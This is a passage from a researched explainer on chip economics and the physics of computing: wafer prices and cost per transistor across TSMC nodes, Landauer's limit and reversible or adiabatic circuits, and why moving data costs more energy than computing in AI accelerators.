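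Small changes in those inputs matter a lot. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* describes the Washington research center's estimates that the same large chip would cost $233 on 7-nanometer wafers and $238 on 5-nanometer ones. Those figures imply a density gain of nearly 1.8. With the measured gain of 1.52, the 5-nanometer chip would cost about $279, or 20 percent more than the 7-nanometer one. However, Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, judged CSET's 5-nanometer wafer price too high.

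TSMC negotiates its prices privately, and rumored prices have been too high before. Jones (2025) recalls in *IEDM 2025* that customers insisted 3-nanometer wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000. Jones's firm later concluded from TSMC's accounts that the price for large orders was thousands of dollars below $20,000. Jones also expects large buyers to pay less than $30,000 for an N2 wafer. But N2 is only 1.15 times as dense as N3E, so if an N3E wafer costs $20,000, an N2 wafer must cost less than $23,000 for its transistors to be cheaper.

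The table also leaves out defects. If they fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of chips of area A with none is about e^(−AD). At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90 percent of 1-square-centimeter phone chips work, but only 45 percent of 8-square-centimeter accelerators. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. The N5 figure is over three times the table's. Large chips are less dense, at around 92 million transistors per square millimeter for the H100, and at that density Bajarin's figure would imply that a little under half of the wafer becomes working chips. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about its exact level.

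### Why wafers cost more

According to Bajarin, a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. About 80 percent of that is equipment, which TSMC depreciates over five years. It depreciates the buildings over ten. At full production, depreciation is about $4,800 per wafer at N5 and $8,700 at N2. The $3,900 increase is less than a third of the $14,000 rise in the quoted wafer price.

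Much of the equipment cost comes from printing. An EUV machine costs about $200 million, and finer patterns need more passes through it. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that TSMC's first 3-nanometer process used EUV for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as its 5-nanometer process. TSMC cut this to 19 in N3E, a later version, by accepting slightly larger dimensions. Manufacturers also used to reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment for the next node. Bajarin reports that this share is falling sharply because nanosheets and power wiring on the back of the wafer need different tools. New factories abroad raise costs less than their critics suggest. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that processing a wafer costs TSMC under 10 percent more in Arizona than in Taiwan.

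Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) gives TSMC's gross margin as 68 percent, so the average wafer costs the company about a third of what customers pay. A rising price per transistor may therefore partly reflect strong demand for AI chips and a lack of rivals, so it doesn't prove that transistors have become harder to make.

Designing a chip is a separate expense. Futu's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* cites estimates of $62.9 million to design a chip at 28 nanometers and $476 million at 5 nanometers. HWCooling reports a cost of up to $725 million at 2 nanometers, which works out to about $7 per phone if spread over a hundred million phones, but $725 per accelerator if spread over a million accelerators.

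Wafer prices will probably rise again in 2027. In July Tom's Hardware reported planned increases of 5 to 10 percent on advanced nodes, and up to about 25 percent for customers who want extra capacity for AI and other high-performance chips. In October 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) reported a further increase of 6 to 8 percent on the most advanced wafers, on top of the 10 to 20 percent already decided. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that Taiwanese chip designers had started receiving notices. TSMC declines to discuss its prices. A 20 percent rise on a $30,000 wafer would bring N2 to about $2.10 per billion transistors.

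### The case that costs are still falling

Those who think costs are still falling point out that a new node's yield improves with time. More than 80 percent of TSMC's N2 test memories worked before production began. If yield rises from 60 to 80 percent, the same wafer gives a third more working transistors. Splitting a large chip into smaller ones that are packaged together can also help. By the defect formula above, chips of 8 square centimeters yield 45 percent and chips of 2 square centimeters yield 82 percent, so splitting the large chip into four gives 1.8 times as many working transistors per wafer. Patel and Ahmad expected designers to make only the arithmetic circuits at 3 nanometers and leave memory and analog circuits on older, cheaper nodes. Moore suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts.

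These savings are real, but designers can get most of them on an older node too, and they have to pay for the more complicated package. The fair comparison is therefore between a mature N2 and a mature N3E. Patel and Ahmad made a similar comparison one node earlier. An N3E wafer cost about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer and held up to 56 percent more transistors, so each transistor was at best about 15 percent cheaper. In a typical chip, density rose only 30 percent because the memory cells had not shrunk, so the cost per transistor was about flat.

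The argument is stronger when based on work done instead of transistor count. N2 transistors are 15 percent faster than N3E ones at the same power, so a wafer with 1.15 times as many can do up to 1.32 times the work. At that maximum, the cost per operation falls if the wafer price rises by less than 32 percent. Alternatively, N2 uses 30 percent less power at the same speed, which saves about $210 a year for an accelerator that draws a kilowatt around the clock at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a wafer costs $10,000 more and yields 32 such chips, the silicon for each chip costs about $310 more.

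The price of a finished chip includes other margins and costs. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's flagship at $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100. The price per billion transistors rose from about $370 to $425. Computing still got much cheaper, because the H100 does far more operations with each transistor.

### Predictions that scaling would end

| Made in | Prediction | What happened | Was the obstacle real? |
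|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s–80s | Light cannot print features much below 1 micrometer | Light still prints the most advanced chips | Yes, but avoided |
| About 2000 | Leakage through the gate insulator will stop shrinking | A new insulator reached production in 2007 | Yes, but avoided |
| 2000 | 10-gigahertz processors by 2005–2010 | Clocks levelled off at a few gigahertz | Heat, which the forecast underrated |
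| 2001 | Heat will stop the rise in clock speeds and power | It did, within about four years | Yes, and not avoided |
| 2004 | Switching energy will reach a leakage limit by 2008–2012 | It has not reached it | Yes, but it slowed progress first |
| 2017 | Cost per chip will stop falling about 2024 | Roughly right | Yes, and only partly avoided |

The limit on printing followed from the formula for the narrowest printable line, k × wavelength / NA, where NA is the lens's numerical aperture. With the 436-nanometer light of the early 1980s, an NA of 0.3 and a k of 0.8, that line is about 1.2 micrometers wide. Moore wrote in 1975 that he expected no basic problems until lines reached a micrometer or less, and he looked to electron beams and X-rays for finer patterns. Engineers instead improved all three terms in the formula. By the 2000s they were using 193-nanometer light and putting water between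 the lens and the wafer, which raised the NA to 1.35. With a k of 0.28, such a machine prints lines 40 nanometers wide.

Around 2000, the threat to Moore's law was electrons tunneling through the thin insulator under the transistor's gate. *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004) listed the two changes that would get around the worst of the transistor's leakage problems: an insulator with a higher permittivity and a gate on several sides of the channel. Both were in production by 2011.

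Nobody found a similar way around heat. In December 2000 Intel said that within five to ten years it would build processors with 400 million transistors running at 10 gigahertz. It reached the transistor count on time but never reached the clock speed. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. In 2004 Frank still used a 10-gigahertz processor as an example, even though he was writing about energy limits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) gives the record at the time as 8.4 gigahertz, which required cooling with liquid nitrogen.

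Frank also estimated how many years were left before each of three energy limits. Leakage would stop ordinary transistors from improving in 4 to 8 years, at about 5 × 10^-18 joules per switch. In 8 to 15 years, signal energy would reach about 100 kT, below which random thermal motion causes too many errors. In 15 to 30 years, it would reach the Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing one bit. The first two dates have passed, but a logic gate today still uses 10^-16 joules at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, which is 20 times the first limit and about 250 times the second. Frank was right that leakage would be an obstacle, but he had extended the industry's trend in a straight line. Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling, which slowed the trend and postponed the dates he had calculated.

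In 2016, Demaine and colleagues similarly estimated that if energy efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, it would reach the Landauer limit in 18 to 59 years, depending on how many bits a computation erases. But the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years by 2016, and at that rate, reaching the limit would take 30 to 98 years.

The industry's roadmap predicted cost more accurately. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, quotes a white paper predicting that die costs would keep falling until 2024, when there would be no more room for the contacts between gates. The cost per transistor in the table above is lowest at N3E, which entered production in late 2023. The headline was wrong, since every leading chip still uses CMOS. The roadmap also correctly predicted that gates would stop shrinking at around 12 nanometers, but it was much too optimistic about gate pitch, which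 was supposed to reach 24 nanometers and is still 48 at N2, partly because of the contacts.

### How far to trust today's forecasts

This record includes only the predictions people remember. Nobody has counted how many others were made or how they turned out, so the record doesn't show that engineers always find a way. The best-known failed predictions were about making transistors smaller, while predictions about heat and cost have been more accurate.

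Engineers have avoided obstacles that came from a particular material or method, such as silicon dioxide or 436-nanometer light, but not the need for 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, which comes from temperature. The plausibility of a forecast that progress will end therefore depends partly on which kind of obstacle it cites, and on whether a remedy already works in a laboratory, as the new gate insulator did in 2004.

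EUV machines, extra printing steps and new transistor shapes kept density rising, but they also helped make wafers more expensive. Past success at shrinking transistors is therefore weak evidence that future transistors will be cheap. Predicted end dates are less trustworthy than the limits themselves, because most forecasters got the dates by assuming that the current rate of progress would continue. Roadmaps can also be too optimistic, as the 2017 white paper was about gate pitch.

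## Is there a minimum energy per computation, and can reversible circuits go below it?

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information always releases heat, at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An ordinary logic gate uses around 35,000 times as much energy each time it switches, even at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that never lost information could in principle use less energy than the limit.

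### The cost of erasing a bit

Anything with two stable states can store a bit. Imagine a particle that sits in one of two wells with a barrier between them, where the left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. If both wells are equally likely, the memory's entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit means bringing the particle to the left well wherever it started. Only one state is then possible, so the memory's entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat

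Q = T × k ln 2 = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules and ln 2 is 0.693, so Q is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

The minimum heat an operation releases depends on how much information it destroys. Frank (2017), in *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, gives the general rule that this minimum is the temperature times the drop in entropy. For resetting a bit, the minimum is zero if the bit is certain to be 0 already. If the bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the minimum is 47 percent of that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, which is 0 in three cases out of four. If the inputs are random and the circuit discards them, it loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules.

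### Tests on beads, magnets and levers

A group in France and Germany first tested the limit directly in 2012, using a single silica bead in water, 2 micrometers across, as a one-bit memory. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. A laser beam jumped between two spots about 1 micrometer apart, 10,000 times a second, and each spot acted as a well. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would cross it only about once in 50 minutes. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser over one second to lower the barrier to about 2.2 kT. They then slid the water cell sideways, so that the drag of the water pushed the bead toward the 0 well, and turned the laser back up.

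The group calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and averaged a few hundred runs at each setting. Fast erasure released more heat because a faster bead meets more friction. Dragging such a bead 1 micrometer through water in one second takes about 4.6 kT, nearly seven times the limit, but dragging it the same distance in 40 seconds takes about 0.1 kT. As the group slowed the erasure, the average heat levelled off at the Landauer limit.

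The bead ended up in the correct well at most about 95 percent of the time, because it could escape while the barrier was rising again. The minimum energy for an erasure that succeeds 95 percent of the time is only 71 percent of kT ln 2. A 2025 review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, attributes the errors to the group's limited control over the shape of the wells. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, solved this by tracking a bead and applying electric forces that mimicked wells of whatever shape they chose. They achieved complete erasure, and the results again matched the limit. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and three colleagues flipped a bit in a tiny magnet, which is closer to a real memory than a bead is, and measured 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44 percent above the limit.

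The newest tests use a microscopic lever that vibrates 1,090 times a second. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an erasure lasting about a fifth of a second comes within 1 percent of the limit. For shorter erasures, the work above the limit is about 4.2 kT divided by the number of vibrations during the erasure. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, or 9 milliseconds, therefore takes 1.1 kT, about 1.6 times the limit. The time needed depends on the device, since the bead took tens of seconds to get as close.

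*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports using such a lever to erase a bit with 78 percent of the usual limit of kT ln 2. The feedback that creates the two wells switched slightly late, which cooled the lever's motion below the temperature of its surroundings. A colder memory has a lower limit, so the second law still holds.

All these tests count only the energy that goes into the bead, magnet or lever. The bead experiment's laser had a power of up to 48 milliwatts, so each second it used more than 10^19 times the energy the group was trying to measure.

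### The philosophers' objections

Physicists often use Landauer's limit to explain why Maxwell's demon fails. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without any work, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. They argue that the demon has to record what it observes, and that erasing the records takes at least as much energy as the sorting gains. In the late 1990s two philosophers of physics, John Earman and John Norton, objected that this is circular, because the derivation of the limit assumes the second law. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, replied in 2003 that the limit does follow from the second law but still helps to explain where the demon goes wrong. The objection matters little for engineering, since chip designers can assume that the second law holds.

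Norton also objects to giving random data an entropy of k ln 2, because the particle is in one well the whole time, and not knowing which one doesn't make it a gas that fills both. Frank answers that physical processes never merge two distinct states. If a former 0 and a former 1 leave the memory in the same state, the difference between them must remain in the surroundings as heat. The bead experiment supports this. Bérut and colleagues knew where the bead had started in every run, but their procedure didn't use that knowledge, and the average heat was still near the limit.

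In 2011 Norton raised a more practical problem with derivations of the limit, which assume that a molecular-scale process can run very slowly with almost no loss. Random thermal motion pushes such a process backward about as readily as forward, and Norton argues that making it finish reliably takes much more than kT ln 2. If so, the true minimum is higher than Landauer's. The experiments show that the memory itself can get very close to the limit, but nobody counted the energy used by the lasers and feedback circuits that drove it. It is still unknown whether a complete computer could come close. Frank calls it a hypothesis that realistic machines can approach the limit as closely as one likes.

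### How much energy a reliable switch needs

A computer also has to keep its bits from flipping by accident. The chance that thermal motion carries a system over an energy barrier of height E in one attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E equals the Landauer limit.

Suppose a chip has 10^11 switches, each running 10^9 times a second, and should make one thermal error a year. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so there are about 3 × 10^27 chances for an error, and the barrier must be

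E = kT ln(3 × 10^27) ≈ 63 kT,

about 90 times the Landauer limit. Accepting more errors barely lowers it. With one error every second, the barrier still has to be 46 kT. Frank notes that this rule is conventional wisdom, which nobody has proved in general.

Manufacturers expect to get near this barrier. *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022) calculates what the industry's roadmap implies for 2037. The gate energy would be about 80 kT for each quantum channel, a single path for electrons through a transistor. Switching a nanosheet would take only about 14 electrons, or 3 at low voltage, so one electron more or less would change the number by 7 percent in the first case and by a third in the second.

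A complete logic gate uses far more than 80 kT, because it has several transistors and must also charge wires and the inputs of other gates. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, expect the typical signal energy to stop falling around 2030, at 0.2 femtojoules, or 48,000 kT. The energy use of ordinary circuits will therefore probably level off at tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit.

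Quantum mechanics and relativity set other limits, but these are far too high to affect chips. The Bekenstein bound caps the information in a region of given size and energy. For a one-kilogram ball 10 centimeters in radius, the cap is about 10^42 bits, or about 10^30 times the memory of an H100. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits a system with energy E to at most 4E/h moves between distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. A single electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, allows about 10^15 changes a second, while chips run at a few billion cycles a second. The theorem concerns the energy a computer contains, which doesn't have to turn into heat. Frank points out that the 63 kT in a reliable switch doesn't have to turn into heat either.

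### Computing without erasing

An operation is logically reversible if its outputs always determine its inputs. NOT is reversible, but AND isn't, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly. It acts on three bits, a, b and c, and flips c if a and b are both 1, so it swaps the states 110 and 111 and leaves the other six unchanged. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. Applying the gate a second time restores the original state.

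Storing every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can clear these results by reversing the steps that produced them, rather than by erasing them. This is called uncomputing. For example, to find a AND b AND c, a circuit needs a scratch bit s for the intermediate result and a bit r for the answer, both starting at 0. The table shows the steps when all three inputs are 1.

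| Step | a | b | c | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip s if a and b are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip r if s and c are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip s if a and b are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scratch bit returns to 0 whatever the inputs are, so the circuit can reuse it. An ordinary circuit would need two operations instead of three. Longer programs can follow the same pattern. As Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* explains, the computer runs the whole calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward. This roughly doubles the number of operations, and the computer must store the intermediate results until it undoes them. At the end only the inputs and the answer are left, and erasing those would take little energy by comparison.

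### Recovering the charge

Reversible logic does not save energy by itself. A Toffoli gate made of ordinary CMOS still turns ½CV² into heat every time it charges a capacitance C to the supply voltage V, because the full supply voltage is suddenly applied to an uncharged capacitance and current flows through a transistor with a large voltage across it. Adiabatic circuits keep that voltage small by raising the supply gradually.

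If the supply ramps up over a time T, the current is steady at CV/T. A current I in a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the whole ramp dissipates

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) CV².

*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) gives this derivation, which holds when the ramp time T is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural charging time. At T = 20RC, the ramp dissipates a twentieth of CV², a tenth of the usual loss. Ramping back down returns the charge to the supply and dissipates another twentieth of CV². The supply is usually a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor and a capacitance, and it also serves as the clock.

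The formula allows a loss below kT ln 2. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), also by Frank, cites an experiment that moved charge through a resistor and dissipated much less than that, as long as it erased no information. Frank's 2017 talk describes a simulation of logic made of rotating molecular parts that would use about 4 × 10^-26 joules per cycle, roughly 1/70,000 of kT ln 2, but nobody knows how to manufacture such parts.

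Adiabatic charging also needs the logic to be reversible. To recover the charge on a wire, a circuit must connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage. If the wire is at 0.7 volts and the supply is at zero, the charge rushes out and its energy turns to heat. The circuit must therefore keep enough information to tell whether the wire is high or low until it has recovered the charge. Discarding that information too early wastes the energy stored on the wire, which is thousands of times kT ln 2.

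### What slow charging costs

An ordinary gate passes on its result after about 0.7RC. An adiabatic gate with a 20RC ramp takes nearly 30 times as long. A chain of 20 adiabatic gates therefore takes 400RC, compared with 14RC for ordinary gates. Each gate's supply ramps up, holds, ramps down and waits over a cycle of 80RC, and the chain can accept one new calculation per cycle. If a conventional chain accepts one every 14RC, matching its throughput takes about six adiabatic chains.

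Each copy is also larger. Łukowski and colleagues studied a type of adiabatic logic in which every gate puts its result on one wire and the opposite on another. Its inverter has 6 transistors instead of 2, and its NAND gate, which computes the opposite of AND, has 8 instead of 4. Half of the 22 gates in their circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers are buffers that only delay signals until later stages need them. Uncomputing adds more operations.

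In such a circuit, one wire of each pair charges and discharges in every cycle, whereas a typical conventional gate switches during only about 10 percent of clock ticks. The conventional gate therefore averages 0.1CV² per tick, the same as the adiabatic gate at T = 20RC, so the adiabatic gate saves nothing. It uses a fifth as much energy as a conventional gate that switches during half the ticks, and achieves the full tenfold saving only against one that switches during every tick. Arithmetic units in constant use probably come closer to switching every tick than the rest of a chip does.

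A longer ramp reduces the resistive loss but gives the transistors more time to leak. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) points out that running as slowly as possible therefore doesn't minimize the total loss. The total is lowest when the two losses are equal. Frank, posting on Hacker News as mikepfrank, puts the largest possible saving at around the square root of the ratio of a transistor's on-current to its off-current. For a ratio of a million, the formula above gives a best ramp of 1,000RC and a saving of about 250-fold. *RENESIS* (2026) argues that an energy figure is meaningless without the speed, because almost any adiabatic circuit looks more efficient when it runs more slowly.

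The simulated gains are much smaller than 250-fold. In TSMC's 16-nanometer process, Łukowski and colleagues found that an adiabatic inverter used up to 5.2 times less energy than a conventional one, and a NAND gate up to 3.7 times less, both at 100 megahertz. A 2-bit multiplier used up to 4.9 times less, and the comparator 2.1 times less. Part of the loss doesn't shrink with a longer ramp. For example, the transistor that returns the charge turns off once the supply falls below its threshold voltage, so the remaining charge isn't recovered.

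These figures favor the adiabatic circuits. They assume that the conventional gates switch in every cycle, and they leave out the wiring of a finished layout and the losses inside the supply. The team's oscillator uses 835 microwatts at 3 gigahertz and can drive about 1,000 gates without much distortion, so it adds about 0.27 femtojoules per gate per cycle. The inverter itself uses only about 0.1 femtojoules at its best combination of speed and energy.

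### Ice River

Researchers at MIT, including Frank, built the first reversible processor chips between 1996 and 1999. Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is the first to combine reversible logic and a resonator, according to Frank in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

Vaire made Ice River in a 22-nanometer CMOS process and tested it in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. The recovery factor is the energy a conventional square-wave driver would dissipate divided by the energy the resonator dissipates. The capacitors therefore used 44 percent less energy and the adder 29 percent less, which agrees with the figure of about 30 percent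 in Science News for the adder. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

These results show that an on-chip resonator can save more energy than it wastes, which the 16-nanometer simulations didn't establish. Ice River's adder may still be no better than a good conventional one, which could be smaller and faster. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* that the company had kept the logic simple and unoptimized, and that a second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area.

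*Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (Peddie, April 2026) described Vaire as a small team with seed funding, whose chips were still meant as a proof of concept. The 2026 items on Vaire's website are press coverage and an award for Earley, and include no measurements from a second chip. In Science News, Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected mainstream use to take a long time.

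### The dispute over ordinary transistors

Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, argue for adiabatic reversible CMOS. Industry roadmaps project that gates will become only about twice as efficient over the next dozen years, because a reliable transistor of any size needs a minimum energy difference between on and off. Recovering that energy would let efficiency keep rising, and the extra transistors from denser chips could make up for reversible circuits' slower speed. Frank has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument about the minimum energy doesn't depend on Vaire's technology.

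Thomas Theis, a research director at IBM, wrote *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS* a few years after clock speeds had levelled off. He agreed that much faster processors would need circuits that conserve energy, but concluded that these circuits needed a new kind of device instead of ordinary transistors. Careful studies in the mid-1990s had found that they had no advantage over conventional low-power circuits when both used CMOS transistors. Theis argued that a suitable new device was physically possible.

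Adiabatic circuits should be compared with conventional low-power circuits, because an ordinary chip that can run slowly can also lower its voltage. Halving the voltage cuts switching energy by a factor of four without any extra transistors. Frank and Edwards account for this in their 2023 models and find that conventional logic gains up to about 25-fold from lower voltages. Fully adiabatic logic, designed to avoid the losses that a longer ramp doesn't remove, can still beat it by up to about 100-fold. But the models leave out the extra operations and circuits that reversible designs need. The largest gains also come at very low power, around a hundredth of a watt per chip, while an H100 uses 700 watts. Even in the best case, each switching event dissipates about 10^-19 joules, 34 times the Landauer limit. Adiabatic CMOS would therefore recover energy that ordinary gates waste, but would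 not go below the limit.

Vaire proposes using more chips to make up for the lost speed. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the speed of an adiabatic circuit halves the energy per operation and cuts the power to a quarter, so two chips at half speed do the same work as one at full speed for half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), cooler chips can also sit closer together, which saves time moving data between them.

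For an accelerator that draws a kilowatt around the clock, halving the power saves about $350 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a $30,000 N2 wafer yields 32 accelerators, the silicon for a second chip costs about $940, before memory and packaging. The electricity savings would take almost three years to pay for that silicon. The savings would be worth more to a data center that can't get more power. Frank and Edwards are counting on denser chips to supply the extra transistors, but higher density has hardly made transistors cheaper since 2018.

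## Why does moving data cost more than computing with it?

Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its capacitance, and so to its length. An arithmetic unit is a fraction of a millimeter across and its wires are short, but the numbers it works on may come from a memory chip centimeters away. Ho and colleagues estimate that an FP16 operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), moving a 16-bit number across a chip takes about 10, and fetching it from DRAM takes about 80. Storing a bit in DRAM takes only about a five-hundredth as much energy as fetching it, so nearly all the energy goes into moving the bit.

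### The energy of a fetch

The best-known comparison of the energy used to move data and to compute with it comes from a 2014 conference talk by Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, who used figures for 45-nanometer chips. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) presents it as the first key insight behind Google's TPUs. Horowitz's range for DRAM is 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) specifies is for a 64-bit access. The table converts all figures to energy per 16-bit number. Its last column uses figures for Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, which *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) took from published tests.

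| For one 16-bit number | Horowitz, 45 nm (pJ) | A100, 7 nm (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operation | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Fetch from the nearest SRAM | 2.5 | 25 |
| Fetch from the largest SRAM cache | 25 | 75 |
| Fetch from DRAM | 325–650 | 210 |
| DRAM fetch relative to operation | 300–600× | 300× |

The A100's SRAM figures are higher largely because they cover the whole path from much larger memories to the arithmetic units, whereas Horowitz's cover only the memory block. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) summarizes a like-for-like comparison by Google engineers, which found that the energy of SRAM access fell only 1.3- to 2.4-fold between 45 and 7 nanometers. The energy to send a bit along a given length of wire fell less than twofold. DRAM energy fell the most, by a factor of 6.3, because HBM is close enough to the processor to connect to it through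 many short wires. On the A100, HBM uses about 4.6 picojoules per bit, and carrying the bit onward through the processor takes another 8.5.

The energy needed to fetch data from off-chip memory also depends on the type of memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate power and bandwidth figures that work out to 3 picojoules per bit for HBM4, 7 for the low-power DRAM used in phones, and 29 for an ordinary DDR5 server module. These figures exclude the energy used to move data through the processor.

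### Arithmetic has outrun memory

In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the memory wall. Suppose a processor needs one number per clock cycle and finds 80 percent of them in on-chip memory. If each of the others takes more than five cycles to fetch, the fetches take longer than the arithmetic, and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold. The table compares these growth rates with those of particular accelerators. The 2012–2022 figures come from Ma and Patterson, and the last two rows compare the A100 with Rubin, Nvidia's current accelerator.

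| Hardware | Period | Arithmetic, growth per two years | Bandwidth, growth per two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 20 years | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Nvidia GPUs, 64-bit | 2012–2022 | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Google TPUs, 16-bit | 2017–2025 | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| Nvidia GPUs, FP16 | 2020–2026 | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| Nvidia GPUs, FP16 to FP4 | 2020–2026 | 4.8× | 2.1× |

For a given number format, Nvidia's memory bandwidth has nearly kept up with arithmetic since 2020, partly because the company went from five stacks of HBM per accelerator to eight. Arithmetic has pulled ahead mainly through shorter formats. An FP4 number takes a quarter of the bytes of an FP16 number, so Rubin's memory can deliver about 38 times as many numbers per second in FP4 as the A100's can in FP16, but Rubin can do 112 times as many operations. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that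 Nvidia cut Rubin's specified bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and left the arithmetic rate unchanged, which widened the gap slightly.

Latency, the wait between requesting data and receiving it, has been even harder to improve than bandwidth. The A100 waits 566 clock cycles, or 0.4 microseconds, for data from HBM. It can keep computing during the wait by requesting data early, but to use its full bandwidth it must keep about 800 kilobytes in transit at all times. Neural networks suit this method because the order in which the chip will need their weights is known in advance.

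### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether a program runs into the memory wall depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte fetched from memory. The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity (operations per byte read), the line slopes upward and then runs flat. The corner is where the memory and compute limits are equal. Each second, Rubin can do 17.5 × 10^15 FP8 operations and read 19.2 × 10^12 bytes, so its corner is at about 910 operations per byte.

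Multiplying two tables of 4,000 by 4,000 one-byte numbers takes 128 billion operations. If the chip reads each input and writes each result once, it moves 48 million bytes. The intensity is about 2,700 operations per byte, well past the corner, so arithmetic is the limit. Multiplying one such table by a single column of 4,000 numbers uses each entry of the table only once, for one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is about 2, so memory is the limit.

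### Generating text for one user

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the model multiplies its tables of weights by one column of numbers at each step. For example, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights might run on one Rubin GPU and use every weight for each token. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 Rubin GPUs.

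- The chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. At 19.2 terabytes per second this takes 3.6 milliseconds, which limits it to about 274 tokens per second.
- Each weight takes part in two operations, so a token needs 140 billion. At the peak rate they would take 8 microseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore in use about 0.2 percent of the time.
- Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that HBM4 uses up to 6.7 picojoules per bit. Reading the weights then takes about 3.8 joules.
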